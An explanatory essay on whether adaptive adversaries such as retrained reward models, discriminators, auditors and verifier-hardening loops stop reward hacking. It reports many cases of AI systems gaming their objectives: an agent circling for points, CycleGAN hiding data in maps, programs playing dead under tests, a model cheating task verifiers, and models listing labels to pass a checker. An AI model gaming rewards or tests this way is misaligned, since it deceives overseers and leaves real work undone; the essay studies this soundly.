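# Do adaptive adversaries during training stop proxy exploitation?

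## The claim and the reasoning behind it

Most machine-learning systems learn by improving a score. In reinforcement learning, a program tries actions in an environment, receives a number called the reward, and adjusts itself to collect more of it. Designers can seldom write their true aim for a system as a formula, so they train it on a measurable substitute, called the proxy. Proxy exploitation occurs when the system raises the proxy in ways that do not serve the true aim. It is also called reward hacking or specification gaming, which Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, define as behaviour that "satisfies the literal specification of an objective without achieving the intended outcome". They had collected around 60 examples by then.

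One proposed remedy for proxy exploitation is to replace the fixed measure with an adversary that learns. The adversary trains alongside the learner, whose real competence the designers want to improve, and earns reward by exposing the learner's failures. An exploit that works early in training should stop working later, because the adversary will have found it by then.

### The boat that did not race

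In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, most people take the goal to be finishing quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. Researchers at OpenAI trained an agent on these points, assuming the score would reflect how well the agent raced. According to OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), the agent found an isolated lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass for when they reappeared. It scored on average 20 percent higher than human players, even though it repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track.

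The true aim here was to finish the race, and the proxy was the points total. The scoring function was also a static objective, meaning it did not change in response to the learner, so the hundredth circuit of the lagoon earned as many points as the first.

A better fixed reward would also have closed this particular loophole, so the problem was not only that the reward was fixed. Krakovna and colleagues attribute the case to poor reward shaping, the practice of giving small rewards along the way to make a task easier to learn. Such rewards can change which behaviour is optimal unless they are "potential-based", which roughly means that the agent gains for moving forward and loses the same amount for moving back, so going in a circle earns nothing overall. OpenAI suggested remedies at the time: human demonstrations, human feedback (a very small amount might have been enough) and knowledge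 carried over from similar games. None of these involves an adversary.

Still, there is a general reason to distrust fixed proxies. Call a rule for choosing actions a policy, and write $J_R(\pi)$ for the true reward that policy $\pi$ collects on average and $J_{\tilde R}(\pi)$ for its proxy reward. A proxy is hackable if there are two policies such that

$$J_{\tilde R}(\pi') > J_{\tilde R}(\pi) \quad\text{and}\quad J_R(\pi') < J_R(\pi).$$

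In the boat's case, $\pi$ finishes the race and $\pi'$ circles the lagoon. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) introduced this definition and proved that almost every proxy is hackable under it. Over the set of all policies, including those that choose actions at random, a proxy is unhackable only if it is constant, the true reward is constant, or the two rank every policy identically. This is because both reward totals are linear in how often the policy takes each action in each situation. When two linear functions slope in different directions, there is always some direction in which one rises while the other falls.

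Nearly every fixed proxy has an exploitable flaw, so it makes sense to want an adversary that searches for these flaws. But the same theorem should limit how much we expect from this approach, because a learned adversary's score is itself a proxy at any given moment.

### What Amodei and colleagues proposed

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) devote one paragraph of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* to the adversarial remedy. They observe that a learner already has an adversarial relationship with its reward function, since it gains from any flaw in how the designers specified the reward. The learner may be powerful, while the reward function is "a static object that has no way of responding". If the reward function were also an agent that could explore the environment, it "might be much more difficult to fool". They suggest that this reward agent could search for scenarios that the learner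 rates as high in reward but a human labels as low. They compare this to generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones.

The paper claims only that this "might" work, and only if the checking agent is "more powerful (in a somewhat subtle sense)" than the agent it checks. It does not explain that sense, though much depends on it. If it means more capable, the remedy is hard to apply to the most capable system available, because there is nothing stronger to check it with.

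A more hopeful reading is that a checker's power can come from information. *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers, the programs that decide whether an AI agent has completed a task. In its training loop, a "hacker" model tries to earn full credit without doing the work, a "fixer" model patches the verifier, and the hacker attacks again. Neither model is especially strong, but the hacker can read the verifier's source code. On 102 command-line tasks, a weaker model in both roles hardened the verifiers against the stronger Claude Opus 5. When the researchers asked Opus 5 to cheat, its success rate fell from 69.9 to 12.1 percent of attempts, though more than half of that drop came from moving the verifier out of the agent's reach before the loop began. When Opus 5 could also read the source code, its success rate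 fell from 99.3 to 63.1 percent. A weak checker with privileged access can therefore meaningfully reduce cheating by a strong agent, although a 63 percent success rate is still far from safe.

Amodei and colleagues do not make the stronger claim that static objectives are the main problem. They list six sources of reward hacking, including goals that the agent can only partly observe, the complexity of the system, and correlations that break down under heavy optimisation, but a fixed objective is not one of the six. In one of their examples, the problem arises because the objective changes. An advertising system shows popular adverts in larger type, which makes them more popular, until clicks no longer measure which adverts are useful. One of their ten suggested defences is to make the objective static, by training a reward function in advance and then fixing it so that the agent cannot influence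 it. They acknowledge that this prevents any further learning of the reward and may create other vulnerabilities.

The stronger claim does appear in more recent work. *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (Beigi, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes existing methods as largely "static defenses" against an inherently "dynamic" problem. A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026), explains how a fixed evaluator can fail. As training proceeds, a language model's outputs drift away from the data on which its evaluator was trained, and the evaluator becomes unreliable on the outputs the model now produces. An evaluator that updates alongside the model can keep up. Yet the survey also lists the mutual adaptation of model and evaluator among the three forces that drive reward hacking, because the two can develop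 shared blind spots when nothing external constrains them. This suggests that the effect of updating the evaluator depends heavily on how it is done.

### Four kinds of adversary

The word "adversary" covers several rather different arrangements, and they differ in what the second system gets to control.

The adversary may be a judge that scores the learner's outputs and updates as those outputs change. The usual example is a reward model that designers retrain during the learner's training. A reward model is a network that learns from human comparisons to predict which answers people will prefer. Beigi and colleagues add a separate network, the Auditor, which estimates the probability $A$ that a response is genuinely good. They multiply the reward by $A^\gamma$, where $\gamma$ sets the severity of the penalty. With $\gamma = 1$, a response with $A = 0.1$ keeps a tenth of its reward.

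An adaptive adversary may be an opponent in a game where one side's win is the other's loss. Chess and Go programs that train against themselves work this way, as does the scheme in *AI safety via debate* (2018). In that scheme, two agents answer a question and argue over it, a human judge picks the winner, and each agent maximises its own chance of winning. The scheme depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie".

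An attacker on inputs changes what the learner sees but not the rules or the scoring. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on pictures with small changes chosen to cause mistakes. A current example is the automated attacker in OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), which searches for vulnerabilities in the company's language models.

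Finally, a task setter chooses the environment the learner must perform in. In the maze experiments in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design* (Dennis, Jaques and colleagues, 2020), the setter places the walls and the goal.

### Min over the learner, max over the adversary

Write $\theta$ for the learner's parameters, $\phi$ for the adversary's, and $V(\theta,\phi)$ for the amount of failure recorded when the two meet. All four arrangements then have, at least roughly, a common form:

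$$\min_{\theta}\,\max_{\phi}\; V(\theta,\phi).$$

This reads from the inside out. For any learner, the adversary picks the $\phi$ that makes $V$ largest. That $\phi$ is its best response, the strategy that does best against a fixed opponent. The learner then picks the $\theta$ whose worst case is least bad.

A made-up example shows how this differs from ordinary training. Suppose driving policy A never crashes by day but crashes on 40 percent of night tracks, while policy B crashes on 10 percent of tracks, day or night. If a tenth of the training tracks are at night, A crashes on 4 percent of tracks overall and B on 10 percent, so ordinary training selects A. An adversary that chooses the track will always give A a night track. A's worst-case crash rate is 40 percent and B's is 10 percent, so the min-max rule selects B.

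For image classifiers Mądry and colleagues write the problem as

$$\min_{\theta}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\delta\in S} L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\Big],$$

where $x$ is an image, $y$ its correct label, $L$ the classifier's loss and $S$ the set of permitted changes, for instance shifting every pixel by no more than some small amount. They trace formulas of this type back to Wald's work on decision theory. The attraction is that a small value comes with a guarantee. If the loss stays low even at the inner maximum, then by definition no change in $S$ will fool the network.

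The guarantee covers only the attacks in $S$, and it holds only if the adversary has found the maximum. In practice, the adversary and the learner take turns improving by some number of steps, and the adversary does not compute an exact best response. Mądry and colleagues had evidence that this was good enough in their case. When they restarted their attack from 100,000 random points around a single image, the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. Other adversaries may not come as close to a best response, and a learner that does well against a half-trained opponent can still have high exploitability, meaning that a true best response would gain a lot against it.

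### Five premises

The argument that training with an adversary stops the learner from exploiting the proxy requires all five of the following, and each can fail separately.

1. Learners exploit fixed measures because those measures cannot respond, and an adversary removes this fixity. Frozen reward models provide good support. According to *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), agents learn to exploit them because no new feedback arrives to correct the loopholes. Repeated response also seems to beat a single one. When Zeng and colleagues collected up to 15 successful attacks and repaired the verifier once, under the same validation checks as their loop, Opus 5 could still cheat it with the source code in hand on 83.3 percent of attempts, against 63.1 percent after the full loop. The premise would be in trouble if exploitation carried on at much the same rate once the measure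 began to respond. Krakovna and colleagues mention a case that points this way: a simulated hand hovered between the camera and an object, and the human evaluator, who was perfectly able to respond, took this for a grasp. It would also be in trouble if learners turned to exploiting whatever the adversary leaves fixed, above all the payoff rule, which decides who scored and usually stays the same throughout.

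2. The adversary can find the exploit in use and recognise it as one. Finding and recognising are separate abilities. Amodei and colleagues gave the search to the reward agent and the recognition to human labellers, and *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* likewise has the user review whatever failures a trained weakness-finder turns up. Beigi and colleagues try to automate most of the recognition. Their difficulty is that a good answer and an exploitative one can both earn a high reward, so the reward cannot separate them. They look instead at the reward model's internal activations. A response becomes an example of exploitation if it out-scores the answer people preferred while differing from the rejected answer in some other direction than the preferred one does. This is a sensible heuristic, but an exploit that happens to lie in the right direction would pass. To refute the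 premise one needs an outside truth, a check that neither side can influence, such as running the program or collecting new human labels. If that check shows quality falling while the adversary finds nothing amiss, the premise is false for that system.

3. The adversary gains only by exposing real failures. It is easy to write a payoff that breaks this. A task-setter that earns whatever the learner loses does best by setting impossible tasks, and Dennis and colleagues show such an adversary building mazes with unreachable goals. Their repair brings in a second agent, the antagonist, and pays the task-setter the regret, $U(\text{antagonist}) - U(\text{learner})$, where $U$ is the reward each agent collects in the same maze. An impossible maze now earns zero, since both agents fail. (So does a possible maze that is too hard for both, which is a real cost.) Debate has its own version of the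 worry: if a false rebuttal persuades the judge as readily as a true one, a debater can win although its opponent made no mistake. The evidence to look for is a high-scoring adversary whose "failures" turn out on inspection not to be failures, or a pair in which both sides score well while the true aim goes unserved.

4. Exploits, once closed, stay closed. For a verifier written in code this is fairly plausible, because a patch remains in the file until something overwrites it. A neural network offers no such assurance, since every update changes weights on which earlier lessons also depend. Beigi and colleagues evidently did not expect the premise to hold unaided. They keep a store of old attacks and mix them into the Auditor's training, so that it learns against the history of the contest as well as the latest opponent. When the store is full, however, it discards the attacks that the Auditor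 now catches easily, and those are arguably the ones it could later forget. Testing this premise is cheap: keep the early exploits and run them against the final version. If they work again, many rounds of adaptation may have produced no progress.

5. Resistance to the adversaries met in training carries over to adversaries not met. Mądry and colleagues conjecture something like this for image classifiers, namely that a network which withstands their attack will withstand any other that relies only on gradients. Beigi and colleagues lean on the premise harder. Once the Auditor has trained against a "Hacker" model bent on evading it, they freeze it and train the final model against the frozen version, on the ground that ordinary training exerts milder pressure. So a method motivated by the weakness of static defences ends up deploying one. It does help: on coding tasks with the model Llama-3.1-8B,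 the share of gamed solutions was 18.4 percent, against 56.9 percent under standard reinforcement learning, though it had been only 3.8 percent before any reinforcement learning at all. The way to refute the premise is to bring in judges or attackers that the learner has never faced. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, recommends scoring the same behaviour twice, once with the verifier used in training and once with a panel of unfamiliar ones. A policy that passes the training verifier and fails the panel has learned only to satisfy that verifier. A fresh attacker, trained against the finished learner, makes for a harsher test, because it can look for the weaknesses of that learner in particular.

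## What stays fixed when the objective adapts

Contrary to the first premise, an adversary removes only part of the fixity that learners exploit. In the formula $\min_\theta\max_\phi V(\theta,\phi)$, training changes the learner $\theta$ and the adversary $\phi$ but not the payoff rule $V$, which is usually as static as the points in the boat race. This does no harm if $V$ matches the true aim. If it doesn't, the learner can look for new exploits in $V$ after the adversary has removed the old ones.

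### Payoff rules close to the aim and far from it

Go is the easiest case because the designers of a Go program want it to win under the rules, and the rules decide who won. This leaves no gap between the objective and the designers' goal for the program to exploit. However, the copy of the rules inside the training software can still be wrong. *Specification Gaming Examples*, a public list that Krakovna maintains, includes a reimplementation of the Go program AlphaGo that learned to pass forever after its programmer applied it to noughts and crosses and made passing a legal move.

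In a generative adversarial network, the discriminator, which is the network that tells generated images from real ones, adapts during training, but the dataset of real images stays fixed. The discriminator can learn any difference between the generated images and the dataset, but not that the dataset is unrepresentative. If the designers want faces of all ages but have collected mostly young ones, a generator that produces mostly young faces matches the dataset, so the discriminator has no difference to detect.

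In a red-team loop, one language model writes attacks, another learns to resist them, and a grader decides whether each attack succeeded. The attacker earns points for whatever the grader accepts, including attacks that are not really valid, a problem that arises with OpenAI's GPT-Red. The defender can exploit the grader too. If the grader counts every refusal as safe, refusing everything earns a perfect score. (A model that grades its own work is worse off still, since the payoff rule then shares the learner's errors.)

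Retraining a reward model corrects its errors in predicting labels but leaves the labelling process fixed. Labellers still have the same instructions, time limits and view of the behaviour, so retraining does not correct their misjudgments of it. The simulated hand that hovered in front of the camera fooled a person, and more labels from the same camera angle would have reinforced the mistake.

Models tend to exploit whatever gap the payoff rule leaves. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026), language models had to work out a general logical rule from examples, and a verifier checked only whether the answer gave the right label for each instance. After reinforcement learning, the models stopped stating rules and listed the labels instead. An adversary could probably close this gap by supplying new instances, which the list would not cover. So an adversary that controls the tests can close some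 gaps in a fixed rule, but only those that a different test would reveal.

### Hide-and-seek

In the best-known experiment on this point, *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) trained two teams of simulated agents to play hide-and-seek. One to three hiders and one to three seekers shared an arena with movable boxes, two ramps and randomly placed walls. Agents could grab objects and lock them in place, and only the team that had locked an object could unlock it. Each game lasted 240 time steps, and the seekers could not move for the first 40 percent of them, which gave the hiders time to prepare. The payoff rule looks almost impossible to misunderstand. Once the seekers could move, the hiders received +1 when all of them were out of sight and −1 when a seeker could see any of them, and the seekers received the opposite. Neither team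 received any direct reward for using the boxes or ramps.

At first the hiders ran and the seekers chased. After about 25 million games, the hiders began to build shelters out of boxes and lock them in place. Some 75 million games later, the seekers learned to drag a ramp to the shelter and jump in. After only another 10 million games, the hiders learned to move the ramps to the edge of the arena and lock them there before building. Baker and colleagues thought this would be the last stage, but at around 380 million games the seekers began to bring a box to a locked ramp, climb onto the box and ride it to the shelter. The hiders then learned to lock every box before they built.

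Box surfing, as the researchers called it, works because an agent moves by applying a force to itself, and the simulator allows this even when the agent isn't touching the ground. An agent that stands on a box and holds it therefore carries the box along as it moves.

Both teams found quirks of this kind. The entry in *Specification Gaming Examples* repeats OpenAI's account of them. Hiders exploited contact physics to push ramps out of the play area. Seekers found that running at a wall with a ramp at the right angle launched them upwards. In rare cases, hiders picked up a box and ran away with it endlessly. OpenAI's *Emergent tool use*, the article accompanying the paper, says that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine in ways nobody intended.

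A hider loses the same amount whether the seeker arrives by ramp or by a physically impossible move, so the hiders treated surfing as one more tactic to defend against. Their defence did not fully work. Their reward kept falling after they learned it, probably because teams of one or two could not lock every box in time. The researchers dealt with the endless running themselves by changing the payoff rule to include a penalty of −10 for straying too far outside an 18-metre square.

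Whether box surfing counts as proxy exploitation depends on the aim of training. Baker and colleagues wanted to see whether competition could produce complex strategies, and they list surfing both among their six stages and among the "small inaccuracies" that the agents exploited. For anyone who wanted skills that would work with real boxes, both the surfing and the defence against it were wasted effort. The experiment had no comparison to show whether competition made agents exploit glitches more often, but hundreds of millions of games against an adaptive opponent did not stop them from doing so.

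A variant in the paper's appendix makes the role of the payoff rule clearer. The seekers earned 3 points for each food pellet they collected, and the hiders lost the same amount. The researchers expected the hiders to build a large fort around the food. Instead, the hiders pushed the seekers into a corner and boxed them in while they were still immobile. This is an excellent strategy under the rules, and the researchers called it "completely surprising to us". The hiders still learned to trap the seekers when the researchers changed a penalty that discouraged hiders from going near the walls. They needed half the training when there was no penalty, but took twice as long when it applied throughout the game, where they learned to push the seekers with a box from a safe distance.

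The skills carried over only modestly. Baker and colleagues retrained the hide-and-seek agents on five new tasks in the same simulated world, and on three of them the agents learned faster and scored slightly higher than agents without that background. On one of the other two, building a shelter around a cylinder, they learned a little more slowly than networks starting from scratch, despite having built shelters for most of their training. Having an opponent was also not enough to produce all six stages of the contest. Only two appeared with one agent per team, no walls, and fixed boxes and starting positions.

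### How many listed exploits involve an opponent?

Hide-and-seek is unusual on Krakovna's list because a second player trained against the learner. In a copy from April 2024, a second player or network clearly did this in only three of the 62 entries: hide-and-seek, the program that passed forever (which learned by playing itself), and CycleGAN. In four more, a competitor or tester may have adapted, but the descriptions aren't detailed enough to tell. Another six involve a learned judge or a human evaluator.

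Three in 62 is poor evidence that adversaries prevent exploitation, because people submit cases that are striking and most systems of that period trained against fixed objectives. The three cases themselves are more informative, especially CycleGAN. This system turned aerial photographs into street maps and back. Discriminators learned to judge whether its images looked real, while a fixed term in the objective rewarded it for recovering the original photograph. The network hid details of the photograph in the map, in a pattern too faint for people to see, and used them to reconstruct the photograph. This raised its score on the fixed term, and the adaptive part of the objective did not prevent it.

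In one of the doubtful cases, a tester adapted without success. A researcher studying self-copying programs wanted to stop them from evolving to copy themselves faster, so he measured each mutant in a separate test environment and deleted the fast ones. The programs evolved to recognise the test and "play dead" in it. He then randomised the test's inputs so that they could no longer recognise it. The programs began to perform the tasks that sped up their copying only some of the time, so some of them still passed. Each change to the test closed one exploit but kept the rule that a mutant passes if it looks slow during the test.

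### The theorem with an opponent in it

Skalse and colleagues proved that almost every fixed proxy is hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises the proxy reward while lowering the true reward. This is true even among policies that already score well on the proxy. The theorem does not apply to a finite set of policies, where a useful unhackable proxy always exists.

The proof doesn't depend on how the environment responds to the learner's actions. A fixed opponent is part of the environment, so the theorem applies separately to the learner's reward against each opponent. Retraining the opponent changes the proxy, but the new proxy is also hackable.

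That sounds worse for the adversarial remedy than it is, because the learner may have to do well against the worst opponent and not merely the current one. Skalse and colleagues describe a robot that should clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 point. A proxy that pays only for the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms. Now add an adversary that picks one room to inspect, and pay the robot for that room alone. If the robot cleans the rooms with probabilities $p_1$, $p_2$ and $p_3$, the two rewards are

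$$J_{\text{proxy}} = \min(p_1,p_2,p_3), \qquad J_{\text{true}} = p_1+p_2+p_3.$$

This proxy is still hackable. Moving from $(1,\,1,\,0.3)$ to $(0.4,\,0.4,\,0.4)$ raises it from 0.3 to 0.4 while the true reward falls from 2.3 to 1.2. But because of the adversary, fully maximizing the proxy now also maximizes the true reward, since only a robot that always cleans every room can score 1.

All of this depends on which rooms the adversary may inspect, and that list stays fixed while the adversary adapts. If the list leaves out the kitchen, a robot that saves effort where it can will never clean the kitchen, however the adversary chooses between the other two rooms. With a complete list, the adversary isn't necessary, because inspecting a room at random would give a third of the true reward on average and so rank every policy correctly. An adversary helps when there are so many rooms that random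 inspection is unlikely to find the only dirty one.

Skalse and colleagues also stress that a proxy can be hackable without being hacked. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) applies their definition to successive moments in training, where an imperfect verifier accepts or rejects a model's answers. In some runs, acceptance rose while correctness fell. In another, both rose throughout the experiment, even though the model could produce hacks from the start.

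### Is it all one reward in the end?

The AI researcher Beren Millidge was at first fairly hopeful about adversaries. *Preliminary Thoughts On Reward Hacking* (2025) proposed an arrangement like a generative adversarial network, in which the reward model and the policy train against each other. In August 2026, Millidge argued that this arrangement does not solve the basic problem.

Suppose the designers add a learned reward model to a simple verifier, and then a monitor that reads the learner's written reasoning for signs of cheating. The learner still receives one number, computed from all three components. Training reinforces whatever raises that number, whether or not anyone wanted it. The result is a more complicated reward function with its own gaps, and a stronger learner will search for those gaps more thoroughly.

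If the reward model also learns, its power to search can grow with the learner's. Millidge grants that two equally matched sides might keep each other in check, but expects the method to work for a while and then fail as optimisation gets stronger. The learner can get unlimited verdicts from the reward model, but the reward model needs human labels to learn whether a borderline case met the true aim or was a hack, and those labels are scarce. A discriminator can be trained on real images, but many tasks have no similar stock of correct verdicts.

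*Verifier Errors in RLVR* describes three different paths of true correctness that all fit the same record of what the verifier accepted. No adversary that learned only from that record could tell them apart. Doing so requires outside information about which answers are correct, such as an audit of a sample.

The claim that everything reduces to one reward is less convincing, because it treats a reward that changes during training as though the learner could optimise it all at once. Ordinary training reinforces whatever paid recently. An exploit has to go on paying for long enough to become a habit, and an adversary can cut that time short. In a simple model, each update multiplies the odds that the learner uses an exploit by some factor $k$, so that after $t$ updates

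$$\text{odds}_t = \text{odds}_0 \times k^{\,t}.$$

With starting odds of 1 to 1,000 and $k = 1.1$, the exploit needs about 73 updates to become as common as honest behaviour. If the adversary closes it after 20 updates, the learner will by then be using it less than 1 percent of the time.

Millidge's own recommendations rely on this reply. They include a verifier that updates as the learner changes and keeps an archive of past hacks, so that the learner has to find a hack no earlier version used. The verifier also only has to make cheating harder than doing the task properly. I think this is the best case for an adaptive adversary, and it turns the first premise into a question about speed. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* reaches a similar condition, that corrections based on audited hacks must outweigh the overall growth of hacks.

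The reply is weaker if exploits have something in common. Millidge distinguishes hacks that depend on one peculiar sequence of moves from hacks that generalise, and places the behaviour of current frontier models in the second group. A learner that has picked up a general habit of looking for whatever the checker misses does not start again from odds of 1 to 1,000 when the adversary closes one hole. The habit keeps earning reward as long as some hole is open. One sign of such a habit would be new exploits appearing faster in later rounds. In hide-and-seek they did not. The seekers took about 75 million games to get past the first shelters and roughly 270 million to get past the locked ramps. But Baker and colleagues believe that arena has few strategies left to find, and the agents began with no knowledge, unlike a language model, which starts out having read a great deal about how people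 cheat.

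## Judges that keep learning: reward models and discriminators

An adversary must detect an exploit before it can close it. The second premise is that the adversary will find whatever exploit the learner is using and recognise it as an exploit. This seems most likely when the adversary is a judge that scores the learner's outputs and retrains on them, because its training data then includes the exploits. Reward models and discriminators are the two common judges of this kind.

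### How a reward model learns and where it errs

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, showed people pairs of video clips, one to two seconds long, of an agent playing an Atari game or controlling a simulated robot. For each pair, the person picked the better clip, called the two equal, or declined to compare them. A network then learned to give every moment of play a number, so that the clip totals $R_1$ and $R_2$ predict the choice:

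$$P(\text{clip 1 preferred}) = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}}.$$

If the totals are 2 for the first clip and 1 for the second, the network predicts that people will choose the first clip 73 percent of the time. Training adjusts the rewards the network assigns until its predictions fit the choices people made. Meanwhile, the agent trains to maximize the predicted reward. People gave feedback on less than 1 percent of the agent's interactions with its environment, and the network supplied the reward for the rest.

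Developers of language models use the same method, with two written answers in place of two clips, under the name reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). They usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model $\pi_0$:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[R(y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0).$$

The second term, the KL divergence, measures how far the policy's answers have shifted from those of the starting model, and $\beta$ sets the price of shifting. The policy that solves this problem exactly gives each answer a probability of

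$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\, e^{R(y)/\beta}.$$

The exponential moves the policy towards the reward model's errors. Suppose one in 10,000 of the starting model's answers contains some quirk, such as an invented citation. The reward model overrates answers with the quirk by $10\beta$ and otherwise scores all answers alike. If people have labelled 2,000 answers, there is an 82 percent chance that none of them contains the quirk, in which case the data can't correct the error. Optimisation then multiplies the odds of the quirk by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000, and 69 percent of the optimised policy's answers contain it.

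This also shows why retraining ought to help. If people now label 2,000 answers from the optimised policy, nearly 1,400 of them will contain the quirk. The judge doesn't need to search for exploits, because the learner's own drift puts them in the new sample. Finding exploits, which is half of the second premise, therefore takes almost no extra effort, at least for exploits that the learner uses often, but recognising them depends on whoever supplies the new labels.

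### Frozen and updated reward models

Christiano and colleagues tested the value of new labels by collecting all the comparisons at the start of training instead of throughout. On the simulated robots, both versions used 700 comparisons. The version with only early feedback did poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score, so it repeated the same sequence of shots in extremely long volleys. The reward model had learned only part of the true reward from the early clips.

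Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) ran a more direct comparison in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained agents on nine Atari games with up to 6,800 comparisons each, and updated the reward model as the agent learned. They then froze the reward model from the best run in each game and trained a new agent on it from scratch. The new agents did not do significantly better in any game than those trained with continual updating, and they did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. They found loopholes that raised the predicted reward dramatically while the real game score plummeted. With continual updating, the researchers saw only temporary episodes of this kind, mostly when the labels were noisy.

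This is good evidence that updating matters, but the labels in these experiments were unusually reliable. In most runs, a program compared the clips by the real game score, an outside source of truth. Runs with human labels went less well, with clearly worse results in Breakout, Montezuma's Revenge and Pong. The annotators tried to encourage promising behaviour, and this produced "reward pits" that trapped the agents in repetitive and fruitless actions. The reward model kept learning throughout these runs too, but what it learned included the annotators' mistakes.

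### Over-optimisation and repeated retraining

In 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton studied what happens as a policy trains for longer against a fixed reward model. Having people judge every version of the policy would have been too expensive, so they used a much larger "gold" reward model instead. It labelled the data for training a smaller proxy reward model, and the policy trained on the proxy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), which uses the same set-up, describes the typical pattern. The proxy score almost always keeps rising, while the gold score rises for a while and then often begins to fall. This divergence is called over-optimisation. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxy models and more training data reduced the problem but did not eliminate it.

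The obvious response to proxy exploitation is to retrain the proxy on the policy's latest answers, and companies have done this for years. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, measured how well it works. In each round, the latest policy wrote two answers to each of 1,000 instructions, and a gold model with 7 billion parameters chose the better one. The researchers trained a new reward model with 70 million parameters on these choices, then trained the policy against it for 6,000 steps. They ran four rounds, usually with eight random seeds. The policy had 410 million parameters, which is very small by current standards.

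Retraining prevented the worst failures. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero once the policy reached a KL divergence of about 200 nats from its starting point. After four rounds, it stayed positive even at high divergence for every tested way of combining the data. Adding the new comparisons to all the old ones worked best. Part of that advantage must come from quantity, since by the fourth round the reward model had four times as much data. But a reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 instructions also did much better than the first-round model, which had trained on the same number. So fresh data helps even when the amount of data stays the same, as the example of the quirk would suggest.

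Gains shrank after the third round, and some over-optimisation remained after the fourth whatever the researchers tried. Average scores also showed only part of the problem. When Wolf and colleagues compared the full distributions of proxy and gold scores, the gap between them widened again at high divergence in every round, though fastest in the first.

Policies that had already over-optimised were also hard to repair. The most reliable procedure was to discard the policy after each round and restart from the original model. When the researchers instead continued training the latest policy, it over-optimised again in the second round, and its average gold score never rose above zero in the third or fourth. By then its answers had become too uniform for further training to change much. Starting each round partway between the old starting point and the latest policy improved results on average,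 but did not recover the seeds that had over-optimised most. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* had suggested that fine-tuning can sometimes recover a policy as long as the reward model still works. These results suggest that such recovery is less dependable.

In the best-performing version, each policy exposed the faults of one reward model, and a new policy then trained from scratch on the repaired one. That result is therefore not evidence about judges that change during a policy's training. The gold model also labelled every round by the same standard that the researchers used for the final evaluation. Human labellers can make the same mistakes every time, so they would probably leave more faults uncorrected.

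### A discriminator for live music

A discriminator needs only its fixed collection of real examples, not new labels. *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (Wu, Brade and colleagues, 2025) applied one to a model that accompanies a live melody with chords. The model must choose each chord without knowing the melody note that will sound with it. It first learned to imitate songs from a dataset, then learned through reinforcement learning to adapt to its partner and recover from mistakes.

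The main reward came from several networks that estimated how well the chords fitted the melody. The policy learned to exploit them by repeating a few simple chords that go with almost anything. One musician who played with an earlier system of this type complained, "it just keeps giving me the same two chords".

Wu and colleagues added a discriminator that sees a whole chord sequence $y$, without the melody, and estimates the probability $D(y)$ that it came from the dataset. The full reward is

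$$R = R_{\text{coherence}} + R_{\text{rules}} - \log\big(1-D(y)\big),$$

where $R_{\text{rules}}$ contains penalties for faults such as long silences or invalid sequences. Training then proceeds as follows.

1. The policy accompanies a batch of melodies, collects this reward and updates.
2. For the first 200 policy updates, the discriminator updates once for every five policy updates. It learns to label songs from the dataset as real and the policy's latest sequences as generated.
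3. After that, the discriminator updates only when its part of the reward, averaged over the last three policy updates, exceeds 1. Otherwise it stays frozen while the policy catches up.

Since $-\log(1-D)$ equals 1 when $D$ is about 0.63, the discriminator resumes learning roughly when it begins to classify the policy's chords as real. It updated only 67 times over 1,000 policy updates, and only 27 of those came after the first 200 policy updates, but this was still enough to change the result.

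The researchers measured harmony as the share of time the melody note belonged to the chord, and diversity with a score that roughly counts the distinct patterns in a set of sequences. They tested on held-out songs and on a separate dataset not used in training.

| System | Harmony, held-out songs | Diversity, held-out songs | Harmony, new dataset | Diversity, new dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 0.368 | 29.5 | 0.362 | 16.4 |
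| Reinforcement learning, no discriminator | 0.476 | 20.8 | 0.447 | 8.0 |
| Reinforcement learning with discriminator | 0.497 | 26.6 | 0.470 | 11.3 |
| Original human-written chords | 0.727 | 27.9 | 0.784 | 11.0 |

The discriminator restored most of the diversity that reinforcement learning had removed, and the result held across three random seeds. The gain in harmony on held-out songs is less certain, since it was about as large as the variation between seeds. The increase in diversity is a little surprising, because generators trained only to fool a discriminator often collapse onto a few outputs. Here the policy had already learned the dataset's variety by imitation, and the discriminator only had to stop it from losing that variety.

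The version without a discriminator lost its diversity even though it kept the KL penalty, the usual defence against this kind of drift, and a bonus for varied choices. Wu and colleagues conclude that the KL penalty is insufficient in their setting. But they tried only one strength, so a heavier penalty might have preserved more diversity, perhaps with somewhat worse harmony.

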